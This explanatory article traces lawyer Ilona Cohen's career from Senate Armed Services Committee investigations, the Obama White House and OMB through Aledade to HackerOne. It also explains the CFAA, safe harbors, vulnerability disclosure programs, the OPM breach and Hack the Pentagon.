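# Ilona Cohen's career, from the Obama White House to HackerOne

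## Who is Ilona Cohen, and how did their legal career begin?

Ilona Cohen is a US lawyer and the chief legal and policy officer of HackerOne, a San Francisco cybersecurity company. Organisations pay HackerOne to connect them with outside testers who look for security flaws in their systems. HackerOne (2022) announced Cohen's appointment on 13 July 2022. According to *Ilona Cohen*, the biography on HackerOne's website in late November 2026, Cohen oversees legal affairs and compliance, leads public policy work around the world and advises the board and the executive team. Much of that policy work concerns legal protection for people who test software and AI systems for flaws. Before HackerOne, Cohen worked at a law firm, for a Senate committee, in the Obama White House and at Aledade, a health technology company.

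Official records cover Cohen's Senate years well, but only biographies cover the law firm and the university degrees. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Legislative Calendar* (2008), for example, gives the exact day of Cohen's appointment. Two of the biographies, Stanford Law School's *Ilona Cohen* and the Federalist Society's *Ilona Cohen*, were written for conference speakers. The Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, notes that the speaker supplies the text in most cases. The two biographies also share several sentences almost word for word, so they probably come from the same account, and their agreement confirms little. In the timeline below, "biographies" means texts that probably came from Cohen or an employer.

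| When | Post | What the entry rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Years unknown, before May 2007 | Private practice at the law firm WilmerHale | Biographies |
| 14 May 2007 to about mid-2012 | Counsel, Senate Armed Services Committee | Official records of the Senate Armed Services Committee |
| Undated, perhaps 2012–13 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (unconfirmed) | Commercial profile sites |
| Nearly four years in all, ending by January 2017 | Special assistant to the president and associate White House counsel, then general counsel of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) | Biographies |
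| After the White House, until 2022 | Chief legal and compliance officer, Aledade | Biographies and HackerOne's announcement |
| July 2022 to the present | Chief legal and policy officer, HackerOne | The company's announcement and current biography |

### The law on testing other people's computers

A hypothetical example helps explain the terms central to Cohen's later work. Sam, a professional software tester, books an appointment on a dental clinic's website. The address of the confirmation page ends in 4417. Sam changes the last digit to an 8, and another patient's name, phone number and treatment appear. Sam closes the page, saves nothing and writes to the clinic to explain the flaw.

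This is good-faith security research, which means testing a system for flaws in order to get them fixed, in a way designed to avoid harm. The method matters as much as the motive, so it would no longer qualify if Sam had downloaded every patient's record to prove the point or asked for money to keep quiet.

Sam still looked at a stranger's medical booking without anyone's permission, which makes the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) relevant. The CFAA, which dates from 1986, is the main US anti-hacking law. Its broadest provision makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer without authorisation, or to exceed one's authorisation, and thereby obtain information from it. The law applies to "protected" computers, which include almost anything with an internet connection.

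The basic offence doesn't require an intent to do damage. Sam meant to open the second page and read it, and the statute has no exception for people who want to help. Sam could argue that the page had no password, and lawyers dispute whether a page that anyone can open counts as closed to outsiders. But Sam would be making that argument after being charged or sued. The clinic can sue too, since the CFAA lets victims claim compensation once their losses reach $5,000 within a year, and the cost of investigating an intrusion can count towards that sum.

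In May 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research. That lowered the risk for people like Sam but did not remove it. The department can withdraw the policy, which does not bind state prosecutors or prevent a clinic from suing.

This is why people are interested in a safe harbor, a promise or rule that research within stated limits will not bring legal action. The clinic could promise not to sue. It could also authorise certain kinds of testing in advance, which would weaken any later claim that Sam had no authorisation. But it could not bind a prosecutor, and it could authorise testing only on its own systems. A safe harbor for researchers in general would have to come from legislators.

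Organisations often publish such promises as part of a vulnerability disclosure program (VDP), which gives outsiders a channel and rules for reporting security flaws, usually without payment. With a VDP, Sam would have known which parts of the website were open to testing, which methods the clinic prohibited and where to send the report. A bug bounty program pays outside researchers for valid reports. HackerOne runs both kinds of program for its customers, so it has a commercial interest in a law that makes testers feel safe enough to take part.

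### Michigan and WilmerHale

Ilona Cohen has a B.A. and a law degree (J.D.) from the University of Michigan, according to Stanford Law School and the Federalist Society. The Official Board's *Ilona Cohen*, an entry on a commercial site that tracks executives, adds that her B.A. was in political science and history, which the fuller biographies don't mention. None of these sources gives a graduation year.

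Cohen's legal career began in private practice at WilmerHale, a large US law firm, according to the same two biographies and HackerOne's. They omit Cohen's start date, area of practice and clients there. The only known date is that of the Senate appointment, May 2007, by which time Cohen had presumably left the firm.

The 2007 job is not a safe basis for estimating when Cohen graduated, because Cohen may have held other jobs in between. Nyne, a machine-compiled profile, lists Cohen as a legislative assistant to Senator Carl Levin and as counsel to Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, without dates. The Levin entry, if accurate, would be interesting because Levin, a Michigan Democrat, chaired the committee that hired Cohen in 2007. But Nyne also lists several of Cohen's employers twice, and its entries are better treated as leads than as facts.

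### Counsel to the Senate Armed Services Committee

The Democrats took control of the Senate at the start of 2007, and Levin became chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Defense Department and the armed forces. The committee appointed "Ilona R. Cohen" as counsel on 14 May. Cohen was majority counsel, a lawyer for the party in control, and served on the staff of at least three long investigations.

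The earliest concerned the treatment of prisoners after the September 2001 attacks. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into the Treatment of Detainees in U.S. Custody* (2008) lists Cohen as one of seven people on the investigation staff. The committee reviewed more than 200,000 pages of classified and unclassified documents, interviewed over 70 people and sent written questions to more than 200.

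Much of what it examined was the conduct of other government lawyers. In December 2001 the Defense Department general counsel's office asked the Joint Personnel Recovery Agency for information on detainee "exploitation". The agency was an odd choice because its expertise was in preparing American troops for capture by an enemy that ignored the Geneva Conventions, the treaties on the humane treatment of prisoners. Its courses included hoods, stress positions, disrupted sleep and, for some Navy students, waterboarding. The instructors who played the interrogators had no training in getting reliable information.

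In February 2002 President George W. Bush signed an order declaring that the Third Geneva Convention, which protects prisoners of war, did not apply to the fight against al Qaeda. The Senate Armed Services Committee traced the legal argument from that order through the Pentagon, where the Defense Department's general counsel quashed a legal review by the Joint Staff. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved aggressive interrogation techniques for use at Guantanamo Bay, then rescinded the approval after the Navy's general counsel raised concerns. The committee concluded that senior officials had sought out the techniques, redefined the law to make them look legal and authorised their use, and it rejected the idea that "a few bad apples" had acted on their own.

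In 2009 the Senate Armed Services Committee began investigating the private companies that guarded American bases in Afghanistan. Cohen was again majority counsel, on a team of five, for its *Inquiry into the Role and Oversight of Private Security Contractors in Afghanistan* (2010). By May 2010 the US military knew of more than 26,000 private security personnel in the country, nine in ten of whom worked under US government contracts or subcontracts.

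The committee found that some of this money was reaching warlords. At Shindand airbase, in the west of the country, the security company ArmorGroup at first got most of its guards from two local strongmen it knew as Mr. White and Mr. Pink. In December 2007 Pink shot White dead in the local bazaar and, by some reports, joined a group of Taliban fighters in a nearby village. ArmorGroup kept Pink's men on for more than a month and turned to White's brother for new guards. The following August, US and Afghan forces raided a Taliban meeting at the brother's house. He died in the raid, along with seven men who worked as guards for ArmorGroup or a sister company. Another contractor, EOD Technology, hired guards through a former militia commander. ArmorGroup had already fired some of the men he recommended, reportedly for passing sensitive information to Pink.

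Oversight was poor beyond these two companies. Between 2007 and 2009, the Defense Department had more than 125 direct contracts for security in Afghanistan, and many of the files had no information on the contractor's performance. Auditors examining one contract in 2008 found that the company had no complete, current list of its guards. All twelve Republicans on the committee attached additional views to the report.

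The last of the three investigations comes closest to Cohen's later field. It dealt with counterfeit electronic parts in military equipment, meaning components sold as something they are not, such as used chips with new markings. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Committee's Investigation into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense* (2011) covers a hearing that Levin chaired on 8 November 2011 and Cohen attended as counsel. The following May, Cohen was one of two majority counsel on the team behind the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Inquiry into Counterfeit Electronic Parts in the Department of Defense Supply Chain* (2012).

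The committee was dealing with suspect parts and the companies that supplied them, and its staff lists do not connect Cohen with hackers, bug bounties or the CFAA. A counterfeit chip is like a software flaw in that the system's owner usually did not put it there and may not know about it, but the similarity is too limited to conclude much from.

The staff pages list only names and titles, so it is also unclear how much of the work on these inquiries was Cohen's own. Cohen and Joseph M. Bryan, a member of the professional staff, were the only people who served on all three teams. Investigations were evidently a large part of the job, and the two with published figures involved reading hundreds of thousands of pages of documents and questioning officials and contractors about them.

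### Leaving the Senate, and a possible job at the consumer bureau

Cohen most likely left the Senate Armed Services Committee's staff in the summer of 2012, though no resignation date is available. Cohen was there for the November 2011 hearing, and the report of 21 May 2012 still lists Cohen on the team, although its credits could include someone who had already left. By September, the committee's *Majority and Non-Designated Staff* (2012) listed a general counsel and eight other counsel, but not Cohen. The eight included Ozge Guzelsu, Cohen's fellow majority counsel on the counterfeit parts team.

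Cohen may next have worked at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but this is the least certain part of their career. The bureau is the federal agency that regulates consumer loans and other household financial products. Congress created it in 2010, and it opened in July 2011. The Org's *Ilona Cohen*, a page on a site that publishes company organisation charts, lists the bureau among Cohen's former employers, and Nyne gives the job title as assistant general counsel. Neither site gives dates, no official record of the job has surfaced, and HackerOne's biography of Cohen does not mention the bureau.

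The claim is still plausible. Both speaker biographies mention unnamed senior executive branch posts besides those at the White House and OMB, and a job at the bureau would fit that description. The dates also allow for a short stint there. Cohen spent nearly four years in the Obama White House, and Obama left office in January 2017, so Cohen must have started there by about the first half of 2013. If Cohen left the Senate in the summer of 2012, any time at the bureau lasted roughly a year at most.

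## What did Cohen do in the Obama White House and at OMB?

Ilona Cohen advised on national security and cybersecurity in the White House Counsel's Office, then became the top lawyer at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Together, the two jobs lasted nearly four years, according to the Federalist Society's biography. During that time, hackers stole millions of records from the government's personnel office, and the Pentagon hired HackerOne, Cohen's future employer, to run the first federal bug bounty. Official documents confirm the OMB post, but most details of Cohen's part in these events come from Cohen's later interviews and from HackerOne.

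### Associate White House counsel

The lawyers in the White House Counsel's Office advise the president and White House staff on official matters. Much of their job is telling officials what the law allows before they act. If the president wants agencies to warn private companies about a new kind of cyberattack, a lawyer in the office might ask whether the warning would reveal classified information, whether privacy law protects any of the data, and whether the president can order this without new legislation.

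As an associate counsel in the Obama White House, Cohen worked on national security, including cybersecurity. On a March 2023 podcast, Security Boulevard's *AZT* (2023), Cohen recalled having "the cyber portfolio among other national security related tasks". The introduction to a later interview, The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulation of AI and Cybersecurity*, similarly describes Cohen as having advised President Obama on national security and on government cybersecurity programs. Neither account names a particular order or legal opinion that Cohen worked on in this post. Associate counsel often specialise. *Boris Bershteyn*, an archived biography of an earlier OMB general counsel, lists regulatory, economic, health and environmental policy as Bershteyn's subjects in the same role.

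Cohen's other title, special assistant to the president, was a White House rank that usually came with the job of associate counsel. The 2016 Plum Book, the Government Publishing Office's directory of political and policy posts, lists one counsel to the president, three deputy counsel, two senior counsel and 14 associate counsel, 12 of whom were also special assistants. Cohen, who had probably joined the office by mid-2013, was not among them because she had already moved to OMB.

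Michael Daniel, Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, said that Cohen "always provided excellent and thoughtful advice" that changed the administration's cyber policies for the better. This is the best evidence from a colleague. Daniel was in a good position to judge, but his statement appeared in HackerOne's press release announcing Cohen's appointment, where nobody would expect criticism. It supports the claim that Cohen advised on cyber policy but does not mention any specific policy.

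### General counsel of OMB

OMB is the White House agency that oversees the federal budget, regulation and agency management, including information security policy. It began in 1921 as the Bureau of the Budget, inside the Treasury, according to the Congressional Research Service (2020). It moved to the Executive Office of the President in 1939 and took its present name in 1970. It had just over 400 employees in 2014, a small staff for an agency with so much influence.

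OMB's general counsel deals with several kinds of law, including the law on spending. Daniel Jacobson, who held the post from 2022 to 2025, was the lead lawyer on spending questions for the whole executive branch, according to Just Security's *Daniel Jacobson*. The two most important statutes in this area are the Antideficiency Act and the Impoundment Control Act. The first stops agencies from spending money that Congress has not provided, which is why parts of the government shut down when funding lapses. The second limits the president's power to hold back money that Congress has provided.

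OMB also reviews federal regulations. Cohen said on the 2023 podcast that all of them go through OMB, which is a little too broad. Under a 1993 executive order, OMB reviewed significant rules from most agencies, but in the Obama years independent commissions such as the Securities and Exchange Commission were exempt. OMB circulates draft executive orders to the agencies they would affect, then sends them to the Justice Department for a legal check.

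Information security is the part of the job closest to Cohen's later work. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, OMB's director oversees the security policies of civilian agencies, and the Department of Homeland Security helps the agencies carry them out. OMB can therefore require agencies to adopt a security practice, and its general counsel advises on the limits of that power.

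Cohen probably became general counsel in 2015. The previous general counsel, Geovette Washington, left for the University of Pittsburgh that year, and the Office of Government Ethics (2015) addressed a letter to Cohen as general counsel on 9 December. The 2016 Plum Book lists "Ilona Rene Cohen" at OMB as a noncareer member of the Senior Executive Service, meaning a political appointee in the top grade of government managers whose post did not need Senate confirmation.

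The December letter also gives a rare view of the office's routine work. The Office of Government Ethics had examined OMB in 2014 and criticized it in its *Ethics Program Review* (2015). Senior officials must disclose their finances, and ethics lawyers have 60 days to check each report for conflicts of interest. OMB had missed that deadline for half of the annual reports in the sample, and the late ones took an average of 244 days. Its two ethics officials also had other duties, and both left during the agency's review.

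OMB then made its general counsel the chief ethics official and assigned a full-time lawyer as deputy. When the reviewers returned in October 2015, OMB had checked every annual report in their new sample on time, and the reviewers closed all 16 of their recommendations. The letter credits OMB as a whole, and some of the fixes may have come before Cohen arrived.

### The US Digital Service

According to the Federalist Society's biography, Cohen was "an integral part" of designing and carrying out the Obama administration's technology initiatives, including the creation of the US Digital Service. The service is a team of engineers and designers that the administration set up inside OMB to improve government websites and computer systems, after the failed launch of HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, in 2013.

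The dates complicate that claim, because the White House launched the service in August 2014, when Washington was OMB's general counsel and Cohen was probably still an associate White House counsel. The biography mentions the service right after Cohen's duties at OMB, so a reader could easily assume that Cohen helped set it up while working there.

Cohen could still have worked on the service from the Counsel's Office. Setting it up raised legal questions about hiring, contracts and access to agencies' systems, and a White House lawyer whose work covered technology might well have dealt with some of them. But the word "integral" has no independent support. According to the December 2015 letter, OMB's ethics officials briefed the service's new employees on ethics in person, which is a modest link to Cohen's later office.

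### The theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) is the federal government's human resources agency. In 2015 it also ran most background investigations for security clearances. Applicants for a clearance fill in a long form about their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and mental health, so the files would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. US officials suspected China, which denied involvement.

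The House Oversight Committee's Republican staff reconstructed the theft, known as the OPM breach, in a 2016 report. In March 2014 the Department of Homeland Security warned OPM that someone was taking data from its network. OPM watched the intruder for two months before expelling it in late May. But earlier that month a second intruder had logged in with credentials belonging to KeyPoint, a background-investigation contractor, and OPM did not notice. The second intruder copied background files in the summer of 2014, personnel records in December and fingerprints in early 2015. OPM discovered the activity in April 2015.

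In June 2015 OPM disclosed the theft of personnel records on about 4.2 million current and former federal employees. In July it said that background-investigation records on 21.5 million people had also been stolen. Of these people, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation and 1.8 million had not, most of them applicants' spouses or partners. About 3.6 million people had both kinds of records stolen, so the total was 22.1 million. In September OPM raised its estimate of the number of people whose fingerprints were stolen from 1.1 million to 5.6 million.

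Cohen has used looser figures. In a 2023 interview, Forcepoint's *Lawyers Who Think Like Coders with Ilona Cohen*, Cohen said the breach affected 20 million employees and a billion records. The first number is close to the total, but many of those people, including contractors, unsuccessful applicants and spouses, had never been federal employees. No figure in OPM's announcements is close to a billion records. In the interview with The Regulatory Review, Cohen referred to more than 20 million personnel records. The personnel files covered 4.2 million people, so this figure combines the two thefts.

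Cohen also told Forcepoint that the intruder got in through a contractor. That is correct for the theft of the background files, but investigators did not establish exactly how the earlier intruder got in.

OPM's director, Katherine Archuleta, resigned on 10 July 2015, the day after the larger theft was announced (Government Executive, 2015). Beth Cobert, OMB's deputy director for management, became acting director.

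OMB's first response had begun in June, when Tony Scott, the federal chief information officer at OMB, gave agencies 30 days to fix their most serious weaknesses in what the government called a cybersecurity sprint. Agencies had to patch critical flaws, limit the number of people with powerful administrator accounts and require a second proof of identity, such as a smart card, in addition to a password. A stolen password is much less useful without the card. The White House reported that the share of civilian agency users logging in with a second proof of identity rose from 42% to 72%.

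In February 2016 the White House published longer-term measures in the Cybersecurity National Action Plan. The plan included a request for $19 billion in cybersecurity spending for the following year, a fund to replace old computer systems, and a new post of federal chief information security officer.

Cohen worked on the response, by Cohen's own account and probably by Scott's. Scott, who appeared with Cohen on the 2023 podcast, called the breach one of the biggest things they worked on and said they had enjoyed working with Cohen and the OMB team in that period. Neither described Cohen's own tasks, but Cohen said the crisis let officials "push through a ton of reforms" and presented the action plan as one of them.

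Cohen draws two lessons from the breach. The broader one, in The Regulatory Review, is that an organisation is only as secure as the weakest part of its systems, so regulation should hold everyone in a supply chain to the same baseline standards. The use of a login stolen from KeyPoint, a contractor, supports this. Democrats on the House Oversight Committee reached a similar view in 2016, complaining that the Republican report paid too little attention to contractors and that security requirements for contractors were inadequate. The Republican report put more of the blame on OPM, which had been slow to require a second proof of identity. Both explanations can be true, because requiring that second proof would have made the stolen login harder to use.

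The narrower lesson is weaker. Cohen told Forcepoint that because of the breach, everyone with access to government systems should have a VDP, a channel for outsiders to report flaws. That would also bring HackerOne business. A VDP might lead someone to report a badly protected login page, but the second intruder used working credentials, which outside researchers were unlikely to spot. A rule on logins would have addressed the problem more directly.

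### Hack the Pentagon

Hack the Pentagon, a Defense Department trial in 2016, was the first US federal bug bounty. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Microsoft were already paying outsiders who found flaws in their products. The department, under Defense Secretary Ash Carter, announced the trial on 2 March. The Defense Digital Service, a small technology team that Carter had set up the previous November, led the work, and HackerOne won the contract to run the bounty.

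The trial ran from 18 April to 12 May. Participants had to register, and the department limited them to a few public websites separate from the systems that control military operations. Within those limits, they had the department's permission to look for flaws, whereas Sam did not have the dental clinic's permission.

More than 1,400 people registered, and over 250 submitted at least one report. The department judged 138 of the flaws to be genuine, previously unreported and eligible for payment. The trial cost about $150,000, about half of which went to the researchers. Carter estimated that hiring an outside firm for a comparable review would have cost more than $1 million. His figure didn't come from a side-by-side test, but the bounty would still look cheap even if he was far off.

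In November 2016 the Pentagon opened a permanent VDP, and the Army ran its own bounty. In 2020 the government told civilian agencies to set up VDPs too. By 2023, according to Cohen's interview with Forcepoint, the Pentagon had held more than 40 bounties, which uncovered over 2,000 flaws.

### Did the White House group's work lead to it?

HackerOne's 2022 press release says Cohen was part of "a core group in the White House" that developed Obama's long-term cybersecurity strategy, and that these efforts "led to the decision" to launch Hack the Pentagon. The strategy is almost certainly the February 2016 action plan, which the White House described in very similar words.

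Cohen gave a similar account on the 2023 podcast, recalling that after the OPM breach officials could in effect start with a blank whiteboard and ask what they wanted to do about cybersecurity, and that the bug bounty was one of the results. The timing fits, since the Pentagon announced the program three weeks after the White House published the plan.

The Defense Department drew a weaker connection in its announcement, describing the program as consistent with the action plan but not as a result of it. The department named the Defense Digital Service as the leader and said the bounty was modelled on similar competitions at large companies. Carter's team could have taken the idea from those companies even without a White House plan.

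OMB and the Pentagon were linked, however, through the Defense Digital Service, the Pentagon's branch of OMB's US Digital Service. Ideas could easily have passed between the two, and the Pentagon would have wanted to know that the White House did not object. Cohen told Forcepoint that there was "consternation and concern" in the White House about inviting hackers to attack a Pentagon system. If so, White House officials were discussing the program before it began, and some needed persuading.

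That recollection makes it more likely that the White House had to become comfortable with the idea than that it came up with it. Cohen was speaking seven years later, though, and did not identify the worried officials or describe Cohen's own position at the time. The White House's work after the OPM breach probably helped the program go ahead by making cybersecurity a priority and new methods easier to defend. It is fair to say that this work "contributed to" the decision, but "led to the decision" goes further than the Pentagon's account supports and comes from a company that was promoting both its new executive and its best-known contract.

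HackerOne credits the group with these efforts and does not claim that Cohen proposed or approved the bounty. One of Forcepoint's hosts went further, telling Cohen that "you started it back at OMB". Cohen did not address the remark and went on to discuss the program's results. Earlier in the interview, Cohen had made the more modest claim of having been in the White House when the program began.

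## How did Cohen get from government to HackerOne?

Between the White House and HackerOne, Ilona Cohen spent about five years as the top lawyer at Aledade, a health technology company in Bethesda, Maryland. By Cohen's account, hiring HackerOne was one of their first acts there. So when Cohen joined HackerOne in July 2022, they already knew the company from working in government and from being a customer.

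### What Aledade does

American doctors usually earn a fee for each visit, test or procedure. A doctor who keeps a patient out of hospital saves the insurer a large bill but may earn nothing extra. Accountable care organizations (ACOs) are meant to change that. They are groups of providers whose pay depends partly on keeping patients well and costs down.

Many ACOs belong to a program run by Medicare, the federal health insurance scheme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Suppose an ACO has 10,000 Medicare patients, and Medicare sets a spending target of $12,000 each, or $120 million for the year. Their care costs $114 million, which is $6 million under the target. If the ACO also meets Medicare's quality standards and its share of the savings is half, it receives $3 million. The share varies, and ACOs that accept more risk must pay money back if spending exceeds the target.

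An ACO in this program needs at least 5,000 Medicare patients, more than a small practice is likely to have. Aledade, founded in 2014, brings independent practices together to reach that size. In testimony to a Senate committee, Aledade executive Cavanaugh (2018) explained that the company also negotiates similar deals with private insurers and supplies software that helps practices manage their patients' care. The software might show, for example, that a patient left the hospital yesterday and needs a call. Aledade shares in the financial gains and losses. Its work depends on collecting data about the patients of many separate practices.

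### Cohen's work there

Aledade announced Cohen's appointment as senior vice president and general counsel on 19 June 2017, five months after Obama left office. Farzad Mostashari, the chief executive, said experience with complex regulation made Cohen especially well suited to the job. Aledade evidently valued people who knew the government's side of health care. Mostashari had led health information technology policy in the Obama administration, and Cavanaugh, who also joined in 2017, had been a senior Medicare official.

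Cohen was Aledade's chief legal officer by April 2018 and later its chief legal and compliance officer. Cohen left within a few weeks of mid-July 2022. HackerOne announced Cohen's arrival on 13 July, and Cohen's successor at Aledade, Phuong Phillips, started on 18 July, according to Aledade (2022).

Cohen oversaw all of Aledade's legal work and advised on deal structures, governance, policies and compliance, according to the Federalist Society's biography. ACOs made some of this work harder than it would be at an ordinary start-up. Federal law restricts payments between doctors who refer patients to one another, and ACOs rely on waivers to share their savings, so a badly drafted deal could be illegal. Medicare also requires participating providers to hold at least 75% of the control of an ACO's governing body, so Aledade could organise and support its ACOs but couldn't run them as branches.

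When Cohen arrived, Aledade had 200 practices in 15 states, covering 240,000 patients. By July 2022 it had more than 1,000 practices in 36 states and the District of Columbia, and its contracts covered 1.7 million patients. HackerOne credits Cohen with having "successfully built and scaled" Aledade's legal and compliance teams. A company growing that fast would have needed larger teams, though HackerOne gives no figures for them.

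Aledade's 2017 announcement also lists an earlier senior legal role at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which makes it much more likely that Cohen held that job than the commercial profile sites alone did. It also describes Cohen as chief counsel to the US Digital Service and the federal chief information officer. Both were part of OMB, so its general counsel would have advised them. The Federalist Society's biography describes Cohen as playing an "integral part" in setting up the service, but the chief counsel role is a more specific claim and fits the dates better. However, Cohen probably supplied the details in both texts.

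Cohen kept some connection with regulatory policy while at Aledade. On 17 April 2018, they spoke on a panel called "The Mechanics of Regulatory Reform" at the Federalist Society's *Sixth Annual Executive Branch Review Conference* (2018) in Washington. Judge Laurence Silberman of the federal appeals court in Washington moderated. The other speakers included Steven Croley, a former deputy White House counsel to Obama, and Jeffrey Rosen, President Trump's deputy transportation secretary, who, like Cohen, had been OMB's general counsel. The society posted audio and video of the panel but no transcript. The invitation suggests that people in the field still saw Cohen as an expert on how OMB handles regulations, but it doesn't show what Cohen thought about deregulation.

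### The law on health records

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) is the main US law on the privacy of health records. It covers doctors, hospitals and insurers, as well as their "business associates", companies that handle patient records for them. A company that analyses records for medical practices, as Aledade does, is normally a business associate.

Such a company has to assess the risks to its electronic records and protect them with measures such as access controls and staff training. It must sign a contract with each practice about how it will use the data, and similar contracts with any supplier that handles the records. It must also put a named person in charge of security. That person doesn't have to be a chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who runs security full-time at many large companies.

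HIPAA also presumes that unauthorised access to unencrypted patient information is a breach unless the company can show a low probability that the information was compromised. After a breach, a business associate must tell the practices concerned, and patients must be told within 60 days of its discovery. The government also lists breaches that affect 500 or more people on a website. Cohen (2024) noted in *How the Change Healthcare breach can prompt real cybersecurity change* that people in the industry call this site the "HIPAA Wall of Shame".

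Sam's visit to the dental clinic's website shows why this can be hard to judge. Sam saw another patient's booking without permission, so the clinic would have to start by presuming a breach. It could point out that Sam saved nothing and reported the flaw, but it would also have to check whether anyone else had found the same flaw and kept quiet.

Cohen took these judgments seriously enough to restrict what colleagues could call an incident. In *Healthcare Needs More Hackers with Ilona Cohen of HackerOne* (2024), a podcast interview by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, Cohen recalled referring to a breach as "the B word" and forbidding colleagues to say "breach" without permission, because so many legal requirements follow from it. The ban would have stopped someone from declaring a breach in an email before a lawyer had looked at the facts. It could not have given the company extra time, because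 the 60 days start when a company discovers the incident, or should have discovered it, whatever its employees call it.

### Aledade hires HackerOne

In the 2023 interview with Forcepoint, Cohen said that after the White House they went to a start-up that had a very good chief technology officer but no CISO. Hiring HackerOne was "one of the first things" Cohen did there. The start-up held a lot of personal health information, and protecting it was a "make-it-or-break-it situation" because the start-up would lose its business if it failed.

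Cohen did not name the start-up but described it as a health care company, and Aledade is the only employer they are known to have had in those years. If "one of the first things" is right, the hiring took place in 2017 or soon after. The story rests on Cohen's memory, and by 2023 they had a professional reason to tell it, but it is still believable. HackerOne's chief executive, Marten Mickos, praised Cohen's experience in winning executives' support for this kind of security work when the company appointed them. That is consistent with Cohen having bought it for an employer, though the praise could also refer to Hack the Pentagon.

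Cohen did not say which of HackerOne's services Aledade bought. In a typical bug bounty, the customer publishes its rewards and testing rules, and researchers send their reports through HackerOne's website. The customer or HackerOne's staff then checks that each flaw is real and that nobody has reported it before. The customer's engineers fix the flaw, and the researcher gets the reward.

Other health data companies have similar arrangements. Redox's *Responsible disclosure* (2025) directs researchers to HackerOne's site to see which systems they may test, and offers payment for notable, previously unreported flaws. Particle Health's *Vulnerability Submission Form* sets a target of two business days for a first response and asks for enough detail to reproduce the flaw. Its program is private, so researchers need the company's consent to discuss any flaw, even one the company has fixed.

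Companies already have other ways to find flaws, including automated scanners and penetration tests, in which a hired team attacks a system for a set period. Cohen told Forcepoint that penetration tests are useful but only periodic, whereas outside researchers can keep looking as the software changes. Cohen also said that scanners produce too many false alarms, which researchers have a reason to avoid because they aren't paid for them. The argument about timing is stronger, because a weak report takes little effort to send. Some researchers will send one in the hope of being paid, and somebody still has to read it.

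Cohen also defends bounties on cost. On the 2024 podcast, they compared the average payment for a flaw reported through HackerOne, $1,000, with the average cost of a data breach, about $4.5 million. The comparison is a little unfair, since most flaws would never lead to a breach and customers pay for more than the rewards. But on those figures, a bounty would cover the cost of its rewards if even one in every 4,500 paid reports prevented an average breach.

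One of Forcepoint's hosts suggested that a company should get its own security in order before inviting hackers in. Cohen answered "yes and no". HackerOne's customers range from beginners to companies with large security teams, and she thought both benefit. Outside reports could quickly show a company without a CISO where its worst problems are. But the reports only help if somebody fixes the flaws, and a company that ignores a warning may look worse to a regulator than one that never received it. Aledade's chief technology officer presumably had to make sure the fixes happened.

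A security researcher may see patients' records while proving that a flaw in a company's system is real. Cohen wrote in 2024 that, on the strictest reading of HIPAA's rules, the company might have to treat this as a breach. The company can sign a business associate contract with the researcher, but the obligations may put off someone who only wants to report a flaw. It can also limit testing to a copy of its system with invented patient records, but the copy may not have all the flaws of the real one. Cohen has since asked policymakers to clarify the rule.

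### The move to HackerOne

HackerOne had been growing for about a decade when Cohen joined. It raised $25 million from investors in 2015 (Hackett, *HackerOne, a computer bug bounty firm, raises $25 million*, 2015). The company's premise was that many hackers would rather help companies than harm them if the incentives were right. By 2022 its customers included the Defense Department, Google, Microsoft, Goldman Sachs, General Motors and Nintendo.

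HackerOne was also trying to become more than a bug bounty company. It had begun to describe its business as "Attack Resistance Management", a marketing term for combining the work of hackers with tools that find and monitor all of a customer's systems. Many organisations lose track of old websites and servers, so they can't have them tested. Within a year of joining, Cohen was promoting HackerOne's penetration tests and a new service for reviewing software code, and said that customers wanted "a one-stop shop".

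HackerOne's business depends heavily on trust because the company holds descriptions of flaws that its customers have not fixed. On 1 July 2022, less than two weeks before announcing Cohen's appointment, the company disclosed that an employee had taken information from researchers' reports and tried to collect rewards from customers for the same flaws. HackerOne had fired the employee.

Cohen joined as chief legal officer, chief policy officer and corporate secretary. A chief legal officer manages a company's contracts, disputes and legal risks, and a corporate secretary handles the board's formal business, such as meetings and records. The policy job was to deal with governments. HackerOne said Cohen would build out its public policy team and develop the legal department as the company grew. Mickos added that Cohen would help promote the company's approach "in Washington and beyond", so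 the policy work had a commercial purpose from the start.

In HackerOne's press release, Cohen said they had admired the company "ever since Hack The Pentagon" and were drawn to companies with a mission. They gave Forcepoint a fuller explanation the following year. In the White House, they said, it had been easy to feel good about the work at the end of the day, and that was harder to find in the private sector. HackerOne came close because its work for the Pentagon and other agencies let Cohen feel they were helping to protect military personnel and their data. Cohen may well have cared about that after spending five years on the staff of the Senate Armed Services Committee.

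Cohen's job at Aledade was mostly about health care law, but it also involved deciding, as a customer, whether letting hackers test a company's systems was worth the risk. Michael Daniel, a former White House colleague, evidently thought of the Aledade years as time away from cybersecurity, since he said it was great to have Cohen "back in the cybersecurity field".

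## What has Cohen argued for at HackerOne?

At HackerOne, Ilona Cohen has argued that people who test systems in good faith need legal protection, and that more organisations should have to accept their reports. Cohen first made this case for ordinary software, and from 2024 pressed for the same protection for people who test AI. In early December 2026, the contractor bill Cohen supports had not become law, and the protection HackerOne had written for AI testers was voluntary.

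### Security research and the Justice Department

The biggest legal change came on 19 May 2022, shortly before Cohen joined, when the Justice Department adopted a policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the CFAA. According to iTnews' *'White hat' hackers no longer risk prosecution by the US*, prosecutors must also consult the department's computer crime section if they want to bring CFAA charges. That makes it harder for a single prosecutor who knows little about security testing to treat a tester as a criminal.

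ITPro's *Ethical hackers handed lifeline in controversial US cyber crime review* pointed out that the department gave no concrete guidance on which activities the policy protects. A researcher who opens one patient's record to prove a flaw is probably safe, but one who opens 20 has to rely on the prosecutor's leniency.

Cohen sees the policy as great progress. Cohen told Connecticut Public (2024) that when Hack the Pentagon began in 2016, legal protection for such researchers was "very far afield from anything that anyone could have conceived". That slightly overstates the change, because the Librarian of Congress had already approved a copyright exemption for good-faith security research in 2015.

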